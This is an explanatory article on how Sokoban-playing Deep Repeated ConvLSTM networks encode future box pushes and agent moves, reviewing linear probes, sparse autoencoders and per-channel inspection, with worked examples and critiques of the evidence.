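# How Sokoban-playing DRC networks store future box pushes and agent moves in hidden channels

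## Sokoban and the DRC network

A Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network is a recurrent neural network that carries an internal state forward from one moment to the next. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the design at DeepMind in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* and trained it on several games, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They used model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out moves, receives rewards and adjusts its weights to make rewarding moves more likely. The networks had no game simulator or built-in planning algorithm, but after training they played as though they looked ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used simple classifiers to decode future moves from the internal state of one such network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels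 and Plan Extension Kernels*, found single channels that store future moves in a second network.

### The game and its levels

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with some boxes and an equal number of target squares. The agent moves up, down, left or right one square at a time. When it steps into a box's square, it pushes the box one square in the same direction, if the square beyond is free. The level ends when every box is on a target.

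Sokoban is difficult mostly because the agent can push boxes but never pull them. To push a box to the right, the agent has to stand on its left. A box in a corner can never move again, because walls occupy both squares from which the agent could push it out. Unless the corner is a target, the level can no longer be solved. A box against a straight outer wall can slide along the wall but cannot leave it. An early push can therefore make a level unsolvable long before the score reflects it. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so researchers don't expect to find a method that stays fast as levels grow.

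Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the second network with these rewards: +10 for solving the level, +1 for a box moved onto a target, −1 for a box moved off one, and −0.1 for every step. A four-box level solved in 30 steps, with no box ever leaving its target, yields 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. An attempt that blocks a box and runs to the evaluation limit of 120 steps loses 12 points in step costs alone. Training also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so that a point 30 steps away weighs about 0.4 of a point now. The step cost and the discount together favour putting a nearby box on a target at once, which is sometimes the very push that makes the level unsolvable. (Guez and colleagues had charged only 0.01 per step.)

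The levels come from Boxoban, a collection released by Guez and colleagues. Each level is 10×10 squares and has four boxes. The outermost ring is always wall, which leaves 8×8 squares to play on. The unfiltered training set contains 900,000 randomly generated levels. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues kept only levels that a small one-layer DRC network, with its memory reset at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts. The hard set contains 3,332 levels that a larger DRC network also failed to solve in ten attempts. These levels are hard for DRC networks, but not necessarily for people or search programs. Because the filter favours levels that a network without memory cannot solve, the medium set is useful for testing whether longer computation helps.

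### From the board to a move

The name DRC(3,3) means that the network has three layers and runs all of them three times per game step. A step is one move, and a tick is one of the three passes through the layers within a step. Layers and ticks are both numbered from 0 to 2. Bush and colleagues count layers from 1, so their layer 3 is layer 2 here.

The picture of the board first passes through an encoder made of convolutional layers. A convolution computes the output at each square from a small patch of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The second network's encoder has two such layers with 4×4 filters and no nonlinear function between them, so the whole encoder is a linear map. Its output goes to all three later layers at every tick.

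Those layers are ConvLSTMs, a convolutional version of the long short-term memory unit, which is a recurrent design that controls its memory with gates. Each layer keeps two arrays: the cell state c, which is its internal memory, and the hidden state h, which it passes to other layers. At every tick, a layer takes in the encoder's output, its own hidden state from the previous tick and the current hidden state of the layer below. Layer 0 has no layer below it, so it receives layer 2's hidden state from the previous tick instead. The stack therefore forms a loop, with nine layer computations in sequence before each move. The weights differ between layers but stay the same across ticks, so each tick applies the same operation to the previous tick's result.

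A 3×3 convolution moves information only one square, so information travels at most nine squares per step through the three layers. Guez and colleagues added a shortcut called pool-and-inject. For each channel, the network computes the mean and maximum over the whole board, combines them linearly and copies the result to every square as an extra input on the next pass. The pooled values indicate that a channel is active somewhere, but not where. Networks without the shortcut learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance. Another input array marks the edge of the board with ones and the interior with zeros.

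After the last tick, the hidden state of layer 2 goes to a fully connected network with 256 hidden units. One output gives a probability for each possible move. The other estimates the reward still to come, called the value, which is used during training as a baseline for judging the moves the agent tried. In the second network, this final stage takes 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 inputs and holds roughly 0.8 million of the network's 1.29 million weights. It also limits the network to 10×10 boards, although the convolutional layers could run on a board of any size.

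### The gates

Taufeeque and colleagues write the update of a layer in the second network as two equations:

c = f · c(previous) + i · j

h = o · tanh(c)

The multiplications apply separately to each square and channel, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. The gates f, i, j and o are arrays of the same shape as c, and the layer recomputes them at each tick from convolutions of its inputs. Gate i supplies new content, which can be positive or negative, and gate j, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it enters the memory. The forget gate f, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps. The output gate o scales the values that other layers read. It ranges from −1 to 1, so it can also reverse their sign.

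Suppose the old memory at one square is 0.8, with f = 0.5, i = 0.9, j = 1 and o = 0.5. The new memory is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, and the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(1.3), or about 0.43. With o = −0.5, the same memory would give a hidden state of about −0.43. Guez and colleagues instead keep the output gate between 0 and 1, and they use i for the gate called j here.

In this network, most information evidently passes from one step to the next through h and the convolutions that read it, and much less through the term f · c(previous). When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state c with its average value at the first tick of every step, performance fell by about 21%. Doing the same to f reduced performance by less than 3%, but when they replaced i, j, o or h, the network solved no levels at all. Their analysis therefore concentrates on h, while Bush and colleagues worked with c in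 the first network.

### One number for each square and channel

The convolutions in these layers pad the edges of their input, so the output has as many rows and columns as the board. In the second network, each layer's hidden state is therefore a stack of 32 channels, each a 10×10 grid. L1H17 means layer 1, hidden state, channel 17. The three layers have 96 hidden-state channels in total, and each channel holds one number for each square of the board.

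This layout suits storing information about each square at that square's position. Sokoban's rules are local and the same everywhere, and so are the network's weights, so a 3×3 filter that responds to a box with free floor on its right does so wherever the box is. Bush and colleagues therefore expected the network to represent facts about individual squares rather than about the board as a whole, and they chose what to look for accordingly.

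The architecture does not enforce such a code, however. The rewards depend only on moves, and training can spread one fact over a dozen channels, mix several facts in one channel, or store a fact about one square at its neighbour. Taufeeque and colleagues found the last of these in the second network, where the patterns in the channels sit a square or two away from the squares they correspond to. They estimated the shift for each channel by testing displacements of up to two squares in each direction, and corrected for it before displaying any channel. Reading a channel's value for a given square in that network therefore depends on the estimated shift.

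### Two trained networks

The two groups studied separately trained networks of the same general design.

| | First network (Bush and colleagues) | Second network (Taufeeque and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Symbolic array, 8×8×7 | Colour image, 10×10, one pixel per square |
| Training | 250 million transitions | 2 billion steps |
| Training levels | Boxoban, unfiltered | Boxoban, unfiltered |
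| Layers, ticks, channels per layer | 3, 3, 32 | 3, 3, 32 |
| Size of one layer's state array | 8×8×32 | 10×10×32 |

The two networks may differ in skill as well as in wiring, because the first trained for 250 million steps and the second for 2 billion. The second network solved 66.6% of medium validation levels after 500 million steps and 76.6% after 2 billion. Each training run also starts from random weights, so channel 17 of layer 1 in one network has no particular relation to channel 17 of layer 1 in the other.

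The fully trained second network solved 99.3% of levels in the unfiltered test set and 76.6% in the medium set. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the effect of thinking steps on the medium set, which left more room for improvement. During these steps, at the start of a level, the experimenter holds the agent still while the network continues to compute. Six thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7 percentage points, to about 81.3%. Adding more steps, up to a total of sixteen, slightly lowered the rate.

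### What the behaviour showed

Guez and colleagues had already found that their own DRC networks gained about 5% on medium levels when given up to ten extra steps. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped state showed no such improvement. They took what they called a behaviourist approach, judging planning by whether the agent coped with new situations, learned from little data and made use of extra time, rather than by its internal mechanism. In a test of how well the agent coped with new situations, a DRC(3,3) trained on levels with four boxes lost only 3.5% in performance on levels with seven.

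In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found that the extra time helped most on levels whose shortest solution is long. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not with none, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early on average when it had no thinking steps. This fits the pull towards quick rewards described above, since without extra computation the agent takes the nearby point and blocks the rest of the level.

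The agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it was without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels after merging overlapping ones. Most began within the first five steps of a level, and adding six thinking steps at the start, during which the agent stands still, removed about 75% of these early cycles. In a more direct test, they stopped the agent just before a cycle of N steps and gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of cases, the agent then followed the same route as it had after the original cycle for 30 steps or more. This suggests that the circles matter because they give the network time to compute.

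It is harder to tell whether training produced pacing for that purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that a network without memory, trained on the same task for just as long, almost never walks in circles, so training can remove the habit where it does harm. But a memoryless network that returns to an earlier position gets the same input with the same weights, so it is liable to circle forever. Circling therefore harms it far more than it harms the DRC network, and the comparison is weak evidence about whether training would also have removed a useless habit that did little harm.

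All of this is compatible with a network that forms a plan and improves it, and also with one that never represents a future move. Extra ticks might let a long chain of learned rules of thumb finish, each reacting to the present board, and the last rule might block a greedy push. Taufeeque and colleagues could not rule out heuristics that take several steps to compute. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Pacing Outside the Box*, their summary for a general audience, that the details of the internal process "remain mysterious". Bush and colleagues likewise treated the behaviour of DRC agents as only a partial answer, because mechanisms other than planning could produce it.

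In the thinking-step experiments, neither the board nor the weights change while the agent stands still. Whatever makes the agent choose differently afterwards must therefore be in h and c, the arrays that the layers carry forward.

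## Decoding future moves with linear probes

A linear probe predicts a label from a network's activations using only weighted sums. Bush and colleagues used such probes to search the first network's cell state for facts about the agent's later behaviour. Before training the probes, they chose which facts to look for and worked out the correct label for every square of every recorded board.

### Two labels for each square

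Box Push Direction is the direction in which the next box to leave a square will go. Agent Approach Direction is the side from which the agent will next enter the square. Each label has five classes: up, down, left, right and never. "Never" means that no box leaves the square, or that the agent does not enter it, for the rest of the episode. (The paper's figures draw the agent's label as an arrow in the direction of movement, so an agent that enters from the left appears as an arrow pointing right. The information is the same.)

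Take a room of 3×3 floor squares with rows a to c from top to bottom and columns 1 to 3. The agent stands at b1, a box is in the middle at b2, and the target is the bottom right corner, c3. The agent solves the level in four moves. It goes right, pushing the box to b3, then walks up to a2 and right to a3, and finally goes down, pushing the box onto the target. These are the labels that change along the way:

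| Square and label | At the start | After move 1 | After move 2 | After move 3 | After move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b2, box push | right | never | never | never | never |
| b3, box push | down | down | down | down | never |
| b2, agent approach | from left | never | never | never | never |
| a2, agent approach | from below | from below | never | never | never |
| a3, agent approach | from left | from left | from left | never | never |
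| b3, agent approach | from above | from above | from above | from above | never |

The first column can be filled in only after the episode ends. If the agent had pushed the box down first and then right, the same starting board would have the label "down" at b2 and "right" at c2. The labels therefore describe what this agent did, including its mistakes, so an accurate probe has to predict the agent's moves even on levels it fails.

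The labels also leave out timing. The first column doesn't show that the push at b2 comes three moves before the push at b3. If two boxes will cross the same square, its label covers only the first.

### The probe as a calculation

At each square, a layer's cell state holds 32 numbers, one per channel. A 1×1 probe has five weight vectors of 32 numbers, one for each class. To get the score for class k, it multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds up the products:

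score(k) = w(k) · g

Here g is the vector of 32 activations at the square, and w(k) is the vector of weights for class k. The probe predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose there were only two channels, with activations 0.9 and −0.2, and the weights were 2 and −1 for "right" and −1 and 1 for "never". Then "right" scores 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0 and "never" scores −0.9 − 0.2 = −1.1, so the probe predicts a push to the right.

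The probe has five vectors of 32 weights, or 160 weights in total, and uses the same weights at all 64 squares of the board. A 3×3 probe also takes input from the eight surrounding squares, so it has 9 × 32 = 288 inputs and 288 × 5 = 1,440 weights.

The probe has to be this simple for its success to be good evidence that the network stores future moves. Apart from any randomness in the choice of moves, the present board and the network's state determine the rest of an episode. A powerful enough classifier could therefore predict future moves from almost any faithful record of the position, by computing what the agent will do. A weighted sum of 32 numbers can't do that computation, so when it predicts well, the network has already done most of it.

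Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 106,600 transitions from 3,000 episodes of the agent playing unfiltered training levels. They tested them on 25,700 transitions from 1,000 episodes on validation levels. Each board has 64 squares, so the training set contains about 6.8 million labelled squares, though squares from the same episode are far from independent. Each layer had its own probes, which read the cell state after the last tick of a step.

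Every probe was trained from five random starting points, each time on the same trained network. The standard deviation of every class score stays below 0.002, which shows that probe training is stable but not how much a second training run of the network would differ.

For comparison, baseline probes of the same kind take the raw observation as input. The observation has seven numbers per square, one for each thing the square can contain, so the 1×1 baseline has 35 weights and the 3×3 baseline has 315.

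### Scores at each layer

Most squares on a Sokoban board never have a box pushed off them. The 1×1 baseline for Box Push Direction predicts "never" almost everywhere, and those predictions are right 93% of the time. It would therefore score well on accuracy even though it finds hardly any pushes.

Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For a single class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of squares in that class that the probe labels correctly. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the five classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The baseline just described has an F1 of 0.963 for "never", 0.308 for "right" and zero for the other three directions, so its macro F1 is 0.254.

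Averaging the class scores in the paper's appendix in the same way gives these results for the first network:

| Input to the probe | Agent approach, 1×1 | Agent approach, 3×3 | Box push, 1×1 | Box push, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell state, layer 0 | 0.802 | 0.885 | 0.868 | 0.937 |
| Cell state, layer 1 | 0.856 | 0.889 | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| Cell state, layer 2 | 0.852 | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.939 |
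| Raw observation | 0.226 | 0.462 | 0.254 | 0.523 |

The class "never" is easy to decode and raises these averages, since it scores 0.98 or above in every layer. For single directions, the 1×1 probes score between 0.72, for the agent's approach from one side in layer 0, and 0.93, for downward pushes in layer 1. In layer 1, about 10% of the upward pushes that the probe predicts do not happen, and the probe misses about 8% of the upward pushes that do happen. Box pushes are easier to decode than the agent's route in every layer.

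The comparison with the baseline is somewhat uneven. A 1×1 baseline receives the contents of only one square, so it can't account for a wall on the far side of a box. The 32 numbers in the cell state already combine information from many squares, because the convolutions have passed it across the board for several ticks. The low baseline scores therefore show that the labels are not obvious from the square alone, but the network might still only be gathering information about the surroundings that lets a linear classifier make a good guess. An untrained network with the same architecture would be a better-matched control, and the probes that Bush and colleagues trained on early checkpoints come close to this.

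The 1×1 probe's predictions, drawn as arrows across a whole board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to particular targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. The probe scores each square from that square's activations alone, so it can't be what makes the routes connect.

### Where the information sits

Widening the probe from 1×1 to 3×3 raises the score for box pushes in layer 1 only from 0.935 to 0.947. The gain would be much larger if the network stored facts about a square in the activations of neighbouring squares. The same change doubles the score of the baseline probe, which reads the raw observation, because nearby walls and boxes matter a great deal there. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network stores information about a square at that square's own position, and they used 1×1 probes from then on.

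The paper describes the gain from the wider window as minimal, which fits layer 1 better than layers 0 and 2, where the 3×3 probe for box pushes removes about half of the shortfall from a perfect score. Some information may therefore be stored one square away from the square it describes. But routes are continuous, so a 3×3 probe can also use arrows on neighbouring squares to correct errors, even if the information about each square is stored at that square. The results do not distinguish between these explanations. The centre square alone accounts for most of the performance.

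Bush and colleagues also trained probes on 5×5 and 7×7 windows, which have 4,000 and 7,840 weights. The gains for probes on the cell state were again small compared with those for the baseline.

### Testing other labels

Future moves are related to one another in many ways, so a probe can score well on a label even if the network does not store the information in that form. Bush and colleagues tried several alternative labels to see whether any fitted better.

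They first dropped the directions and probed only for whether the agent will enter a square again, or whether a box will leave it again. If the network stored only which squares matter, and not the directions, this should be much easier to decode. Scores rose only mildly, and part of the rise comes from averaging over two classes instead of five, which increases the weight of the easy class "never" from a fifth to a half. The cell state therefore appears to hold the directions as well.

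Next they reversed the labels, probing for the direction in which the agent will leave a square and the side from which a box will arrive. The original labels match the game's mechanics more closely. In the example above, the agent enters b2 from the left and pushes the box out to the right, so both original labels describe the same event at b2. The agent then leaves b2 upwards, which has nothing to do with the push. With 1×1 probes, the agent's approach direction was moderately easier to decode than its exit direction. The difference for boxes was small, which is unsurprising because the push direction at the previous square determines the side from which a box arrives.

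The last alternative was an ordered list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. To test this, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead, from one to ten. Because an action applies to the whole board rather than one square, each probe read a layer's entire cell state (64 × 32 = 2,048 numbers) and scored five possible actions (the four moves and standing still). Each probe therefore had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a 1×1 probe. The probes only slightly outperformed a baseline that used the raw observation.

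Bush and colleagues think this falsifies the hypothesis that the agent plans by writing out a sequence of actions. The result doesn't fully establish this, since a linear probe can miss information stored nonlinearly. Still, the contrast with the square-by-square labels is large. They explain the result by suggesting that the cell state holds something like a map with several routes, without making clear which route the agent will follow first.

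### Probes on the second network

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues applied the same square-by-square method, which they credit to Bush's group, to the second network. Their probes read both the hidden state and the cell state, a total of 64 numbers per square in each layer, and usually read all three layers at once. They penalized the size of the probe weights during training, which drives many of them to zero. They trained the probes on hard levels, leaving out the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then, and tested them on the first 1,000 medium validation levels.

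| Probe | What it predicts | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Box directions | Which way a box will next move off the square | 86.4% |
| Agent directions | Which way the agent will next leave the square | 72.3% |
| Next box | Whether the agent will move the box on this square next | 74.2% |
| Next target | Whether the next box placed will go on this target | 54.3% |
| Pacing | Whether the agent is walking in a circle | 31.0% |

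These figures are not directly comparable with those for the first network. Taufeeque and colleagues pooled the predictions for all classes before computing F1, while Bush and colleagues averaged the F1 scores of the classes. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested on harder levels and used the exit direction as the agent label, the version that Bush and colleagues found harder to decode. The lower score for the agent's route is therefore not evidence that the second network represents it less well.

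The next-box and next-target probes give some information about order, which a map of directions leaves out. The pacing probe did little better than always predicting a cycle, which scores 12.8%. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle, but the result shows only that no linear readout of this works well.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained probes to predict the network's value estimate. Probes that read the whole board explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of its variance, depending on the layer, while those that read a single square explained between 41.0% and 79.2%. Averaging each channel over the board before fitting the probe worked almost as well as using the whole board. They suspect that this probe indirectly counts the squares the agent still has to step on. Because every step reduces the reward, that count nearly determines the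 value. If they are right, the probe's accuracy comes from the stored route, and the activations need not contain a separate value. They also checked by eye whether the single-square probes picked out the values of alternative plans and found no such pattern.

### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels chosen by a researcher. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will have a recognisable meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the 32 hidden-state values at individual squares, with 16 to 64 times as many features as channels. For the last layer, they inspected an autoencoder that allowed eight active features at a time.

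It contained features that fired when the agent was about to move in a particular direction. The team then noticed that single channels of the hidden state did the same thing. They compared the two with each other and with linear probes, using the F1 score for predicting the next move:

| Next move | Single channel | Sparse autoencoder feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | L2H29: 91.7% | 84.1% | 91.7% |
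| Down | L2H8: 88.8% | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| Left | L2H27: 85.1% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| Right | L2H3: 91.7% | 85.8% | 92.2% |

The autoencoder features score 5.9 percentage points below the individual channels on average. The linear probe, which can combine all 32 channels, scores three points above the individual channels for "down" and barely higher for the other moves. Individual channels therefore already encode the next move almost as well as a combination of them, which leaves little to disentangle.

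The other interpretable features similarly matched individual channels. Channel L2H17 marks the targets, shifted by one square, about as well as the corresponding feature does (97.8% against 98.0%). L2H7 is positive on unsolved boxes and targets and negative on solved targets. The autoencoder split this channel into two features, both of which scored slightly lower than the channel itself.

Taufeeque and colleagues judged that probes and autoencoders were not enough to reverse-engineer the network. The probes had decoded a plan, but a search algorithm also has to consider several plans, evaluate them and choose one. The researchers found no simultaneous representations of competing plans and no mechanism for choosing between them. Probes and autoencoders also do not describe how the activations at one tick produce those at the next, so even a perfect readout of the plan would not show how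 the network builds it. The researchers expected more from circuit analysis, which traces computations through the network's weights.

### What a good score leaves open

An accurate probe shows that information is present in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. For example, other layers don't receive the cell state c directly, so where the output gate o is close to zero, a probe can decode a fact from c that doesn't reach them at that tick. A probe can also succeed on one quantity because the network stores a different one that correlates with it, as with the value probe.

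High probe scores could also have a simpler explanation than planning. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a web summary of the work on the first network, raises the possibility that the agent recalls sequences of actions that previously led to good outcomes. Probes could decode a recalled route just as well as one the network had worked out. Bush and colleagues therefore followed probing with two more steps. They decoded the plan at successive ticks to see how it forms, and they added the probes' weight vectors to the cell state to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

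The 160 weights also don't identify the channels that hold the information. If two channels rise and fall together, the probe can put all its weight on one or split it between them and make practically the same predictions. A large weight on one channel may also cancel out something irrelevant in another. The penalised probes on the second network narrow down the candidates somewhat. A sparse version of the box-direction probe, with 63 nonzero weights, still reached an F1 of 73.1%, but that is 13 points below the best version, and 63 weights spread over several classes and layers are still hard to interpret one by one.

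In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that both groups' probes added up information from channels that a person can identify and read directly. They inspected channels only in networks that FAR.AI trained, so this remains an inference for the network that Bush and colleagues probed.

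## Inspecting the channels one by one

A probe combines all the channels it reads into a single prediction, so Taufeeque's team at FAR.AI looked at individual channels directly to find out what each one holds. The second network's hidden state has only 96 channels, so a person can watch every one during play and compare its pattern with the moves that follow. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), another version of the path-channel paper, describes the procedure. The team observed each channel, formed a hypothesis about its purpose, and tested it on recorded data, by editing the channel's activations, or by ablation (replacing part of the network with zero or an average value to see what the network loses).

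### Seven groups

They sorted the 96 channels into seven groups. The counts by layer in the last column come from adding up their channel list.

| Group | What the channels hold | Channels | Up, down, left, right | Layers 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 | 3, 6, 5, 6 | 9, 7, 4 |
| Agent-movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 2, 5, 3 |
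| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 | – | 8, 8, 13 |
| Grid-next-action (GNA) | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 4 |
| Pooled-next-action (PNA) | The next move, across the whole board | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 4 |
| Entity | Targets, and in some cases boxes or the agent | 8 | – | 2, 4, 2 |
| No label | Nothing the team could identify | 21 | – | 11, 8, 2 |

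Taufeeque and colleagues call the first three groups path channels, because together they hold the routes of the agent and the boxes. These groups contain 20 + 10 + 29 = 59 channels, and the remaining 37 are non-path channels.

The pooled-next-action channels are L2H29 (up), L2H8 (down), L2H27 (left) and L2H3 (right), the same four that predicted the next move about as well as a linear probe. All eight next-action channels are in layer 2, the only layer the network's final stage reads. More than half of the unlabelled channels are in layer 0, the first layer to process the board at each tick.

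The entity channels mostly mark targets. L1H22, for example, is negative on target squares. L2H2 is more specialised and activates strongly when the agent stands below a box already on a target, or in similar positions.

Taufeeque and colleagues define high activation at a square in a path channel to mean that if a box is on that square, it will get pushed in the channel's direction. The box need not be there yet, so a box-movement channel can hold a whole route at once, with one active square for each push.

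### One route in two channels

Suppose the agent pushes a box down twice and then right twice. The rows are a to d from top to bottom, and the columns are 1 to 4. The box starts at b2 with the agent above it at a2, and the target is at d4. After two pushes down, the box is at d2 and the agent is at c2. The agent has to get to the left of the box before it can push right, so it walks left to c1 and down to d1.

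| Move | Square the box leaves | Square the agent leaves | Square the agent enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, down | b2 | a2 | b2 |
| 2, down | c2 | b2 | c2 |
| 3, left | – | c2 | c1 |
| 4, down | – | c1 | d1 |
| 5, right | d2 | d1 | d2 |
| 6, right | d3 | d2 | d3 |

Before the first move, an ideal box-down channel is active at b2 and c2, and an ideal box-right channel is active at d2 and d3. Neither is active at d4, because the box stays there. The turn at d2 appears only as a change from the box-down channel at c2 to the box-right channel at d2, so no single channel needs to contain the complete route.

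The network stores the agent's route in the same way. An agent-down channel is active at a2, b2 and c1, an agent-left channel at c2, and an agent-right channel at d1 and d2. These are the squares the agent leaves, listed in the third column of the table. The Agent Approach Direction label that Bush and colleagues used for their probes instead marks the squares the agent enters, listed in the last column, so a "down" label would appear at b2, c2 and d1.

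The two conventions agree for boxes, because Bush's Box Push Direction also marks the square that the box leaves, but for the agent they differ by one square in the direction of travel. Comparing a map of probe predictions with a map of agent channels therefore requires shifting one of them first. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their agent label in the 2024 paper as the same as Bush's, but it marks the direction in which the agent leaves a square, as the channels do.

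### Reversed signs

The real channels don't all match this ideal. L1H13, a box-right channel, comes close, with an activation of about +0.75 on squares from which a box will go right. L1H17 is just as clearly a box-down channel, but its activation is negative on squares from which a box will go down, so the route appears as a dark line in a plot where high values are bright.

According to the team's informal descriptions, eight of the 20 box-movement channels are negative when active. If the signs of all the weights that feed a channel's output gate and all the weights that read the channel were reversed, the changes would cancel out everywhere except where the network takes a maximum over the board. Training therefore puts little pressure on activations to be positive. The probing results could not reveal the negative channels because a linear probe handles them by giving them negative weights.

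Some channels use positive and negative values for different directions. L0H10 is negative on squares from which the agent will walk down without pushing a box, and positive on those from which it will walk up. The catalogue lists it under agent-down. L1H4 is positive for pushes to the left and negative for pushes to the right, but the catalogue lists it as a combined path channel. The counts for each direction in the table of groups therefore depend somewhat on how the team classified these channels.

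L0H14 is a long-term box-down channel, again with negative activations, and it represents pushes further in the future than the other box-down channels do. Its activation at a square fades once other channels begin to represent the same push. It is sometimes also active for the agent's moves to the right, which its label leaves out. L0H24, the long-term channel for upward pushes, does not fade when the short-term channels become active, which is why the team classed it as long-term.

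### Shifted squares

The other obstacle is that the patterns are displaced. The team estimated the displacement with a linear regression, which predicts a channel's activation at each square as a weighted sum of 17 features of that square. Five describe the present board: the agent, floor, boxes not on a target, boxes on a target, and empty targets. The other twelve describe the future, with three for each direction: a future box movement, a future agent movement, and whether the agent's next action is in that direction. The next-action feature has the same value on every square.

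For each channel, Taufeeque and colleagues tried all 25 shifts of up to two squares along each axis and kept the one with the smallest error. For L1H17, the best shift was zero, so its activation at c2 refers to that same square. For L2H9, a long-term box-right channel, the best shift was one square up, so in the example above, its activation for the push from d2 would appear at c2.

Of the 96 channels, 25 need no correction. Of the other 71, 69 are shifted one square up, left or both, L0H0 is shifted one square down, and L1H5 is shifted two squares up and one to the left. The similar directions suggest a common cause. It could be the encoder, which uses 4×4 filters. A filter of that size has no central square, so its output cannot line up exactly with its input. But this would not explain why the shift differs between channels, and Taufeeque and colleagues do not give a cause.

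They then checked all 96 shifts by eye and judged them correct, but their table of shifts and their informal description of the channels sometimes disagree. L1H13 is shifted one square up in the table and one square left in the description. L1H14, a long-term box-down channel, is shifted left in the table and up in the description.

A shift along the direction of travel is difficult to determine. If a box will move right across six squares, shifting the pattern one square to the left changes only its two ends. Whether a channel marks the squares being exited or the squares being entered is therefore partly a matter of convention. In the informal description, L2H5, an agent-right channel, marks the squares that the agent will enter, displaced one square up and one to the left. In the table of shifts, it is displaced only one square up. These descriptions agree if the table's shift is applied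 to the squares the agent exits. When the agent moves right from d1 to d2, moving one up and one left from d2 gives c1, as does moving one up from d1.

### Checking the labels by regression

The same regression served as a check on the labels. If a channel really stores future moves, the 17 features should predict its activation much better than the five that describe the present board. Taufeeque and colleagues report the correlation between predicted and actual activations, averaged over the channels in each group:

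| Group | All 17 features | 5 present-board features | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 66.4% | 20.8% | 46 |
| Agent-movement, including GNA and PNA | 50.8% | 13.3% | 37 |
| Combined path | 48.0% | 23.4% | 25 |
| Entity | 76.7% | 70.7% | 6 |
| No label | 40.2% | 15.5% | 25 |

According to the paper's text, the correlation from present-board features alone is below 20% for all channels, but its table contradicts this. The average is 27.4% for the six box-right channels, 23.4% for the combined path channels and 70.7% for the entity channels, so at least one channel in each group must exceed 20%. A high correlation is expected for the entity channels, since they mark things that are currently on the board.

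The conclusion about single-direction channels still holds after the correction. A correlation of 66.4% means explaining roughly 44% of the variance in a channel, compared with about 4% for a correlation of 20.8%. The agent figure shows a similar contrast, but it is an average over 18 channels, eight of which are next-action channels. The average for the ten agent-movement channels alone is 54.8%.

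The check provides almost no support for the labels of the combined path channels. Future moves improve the prediction by 25 points for these channels, and by the same amount for the channels that the team could not label. Either many of the unlabelled channels also contain information about the route, or an improvement of this size is too easy to obtain to confirm a label.

Like the 1×1 baseline in the probing experiments, the present-board features are a weak comparison because they describe only a single square. A channel that responded to a particular arrangement of walls around a square would score poorly with them, and the future features would improve its score because walls influence where boxes go. The gain for the box-movement channels is large enough that this is unlikely to explain all of it. Each correlation also comes from all 17 features together, so the 73.9% for L1H17 shows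 that the features predict the channel well, but not that downward pushes contribute most of the prediction.

Taufeeque and colleagues regard the correlations as lower bounds because the features are binary, while activations grow and fade gradually. The features also record only what the agent eventually did, so if a channel holds a route that the network later drops, it counts as an error in the regression. Finally, the features do not distinguish moves in the near future from distant ones.

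A next-action channel can have a sensible label and still score low. L2H28, the grid-next-action channel for "up", reaches only 15.4%, the lowest value of any labelled channel. By definition, it is active on the agent's square when the agent's next move is up. A weighted sum cannot express that combination, because it can only add separate terms for the agent's square and the next move.

### What the labels rest on

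The researchers who developed the account of the network also labelled its channels. The paper describes no independent labelling by a second person, which would have shown how often two observers choose the same group. The researchers' informal notes, published as a table, show their uncertainty with many question marks. The note for L1H14 reads "longer-term down moves?", but the catalogue lists the channel as long-term box-down without qualification. The notes cover 77 of the 96 channels. Of the 19 missing channels, 14 are unlabelled. The other five, L0H31 (box-left) and four combined path channels, have labels but no descriptions.

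"Combined path" is the largest group and also the least uniform. It makes up almost half of the 59 path channels, and it contains channels as different as these:

- L2H0 is negative for box moves in every direction.
- L2H17 is mainly a target channel, with about +0.75 on targets and −0.3 on squares where a box will be.
- L1H2 and L1H23 are, according to their descriptions, negative for box moves to the left and nothing else, which would make them box-movement channels.
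- L2H25 is "unclear", apart from one square whose value rises steadily in the second half of the episode and may track the elapsed time or the expected reward.

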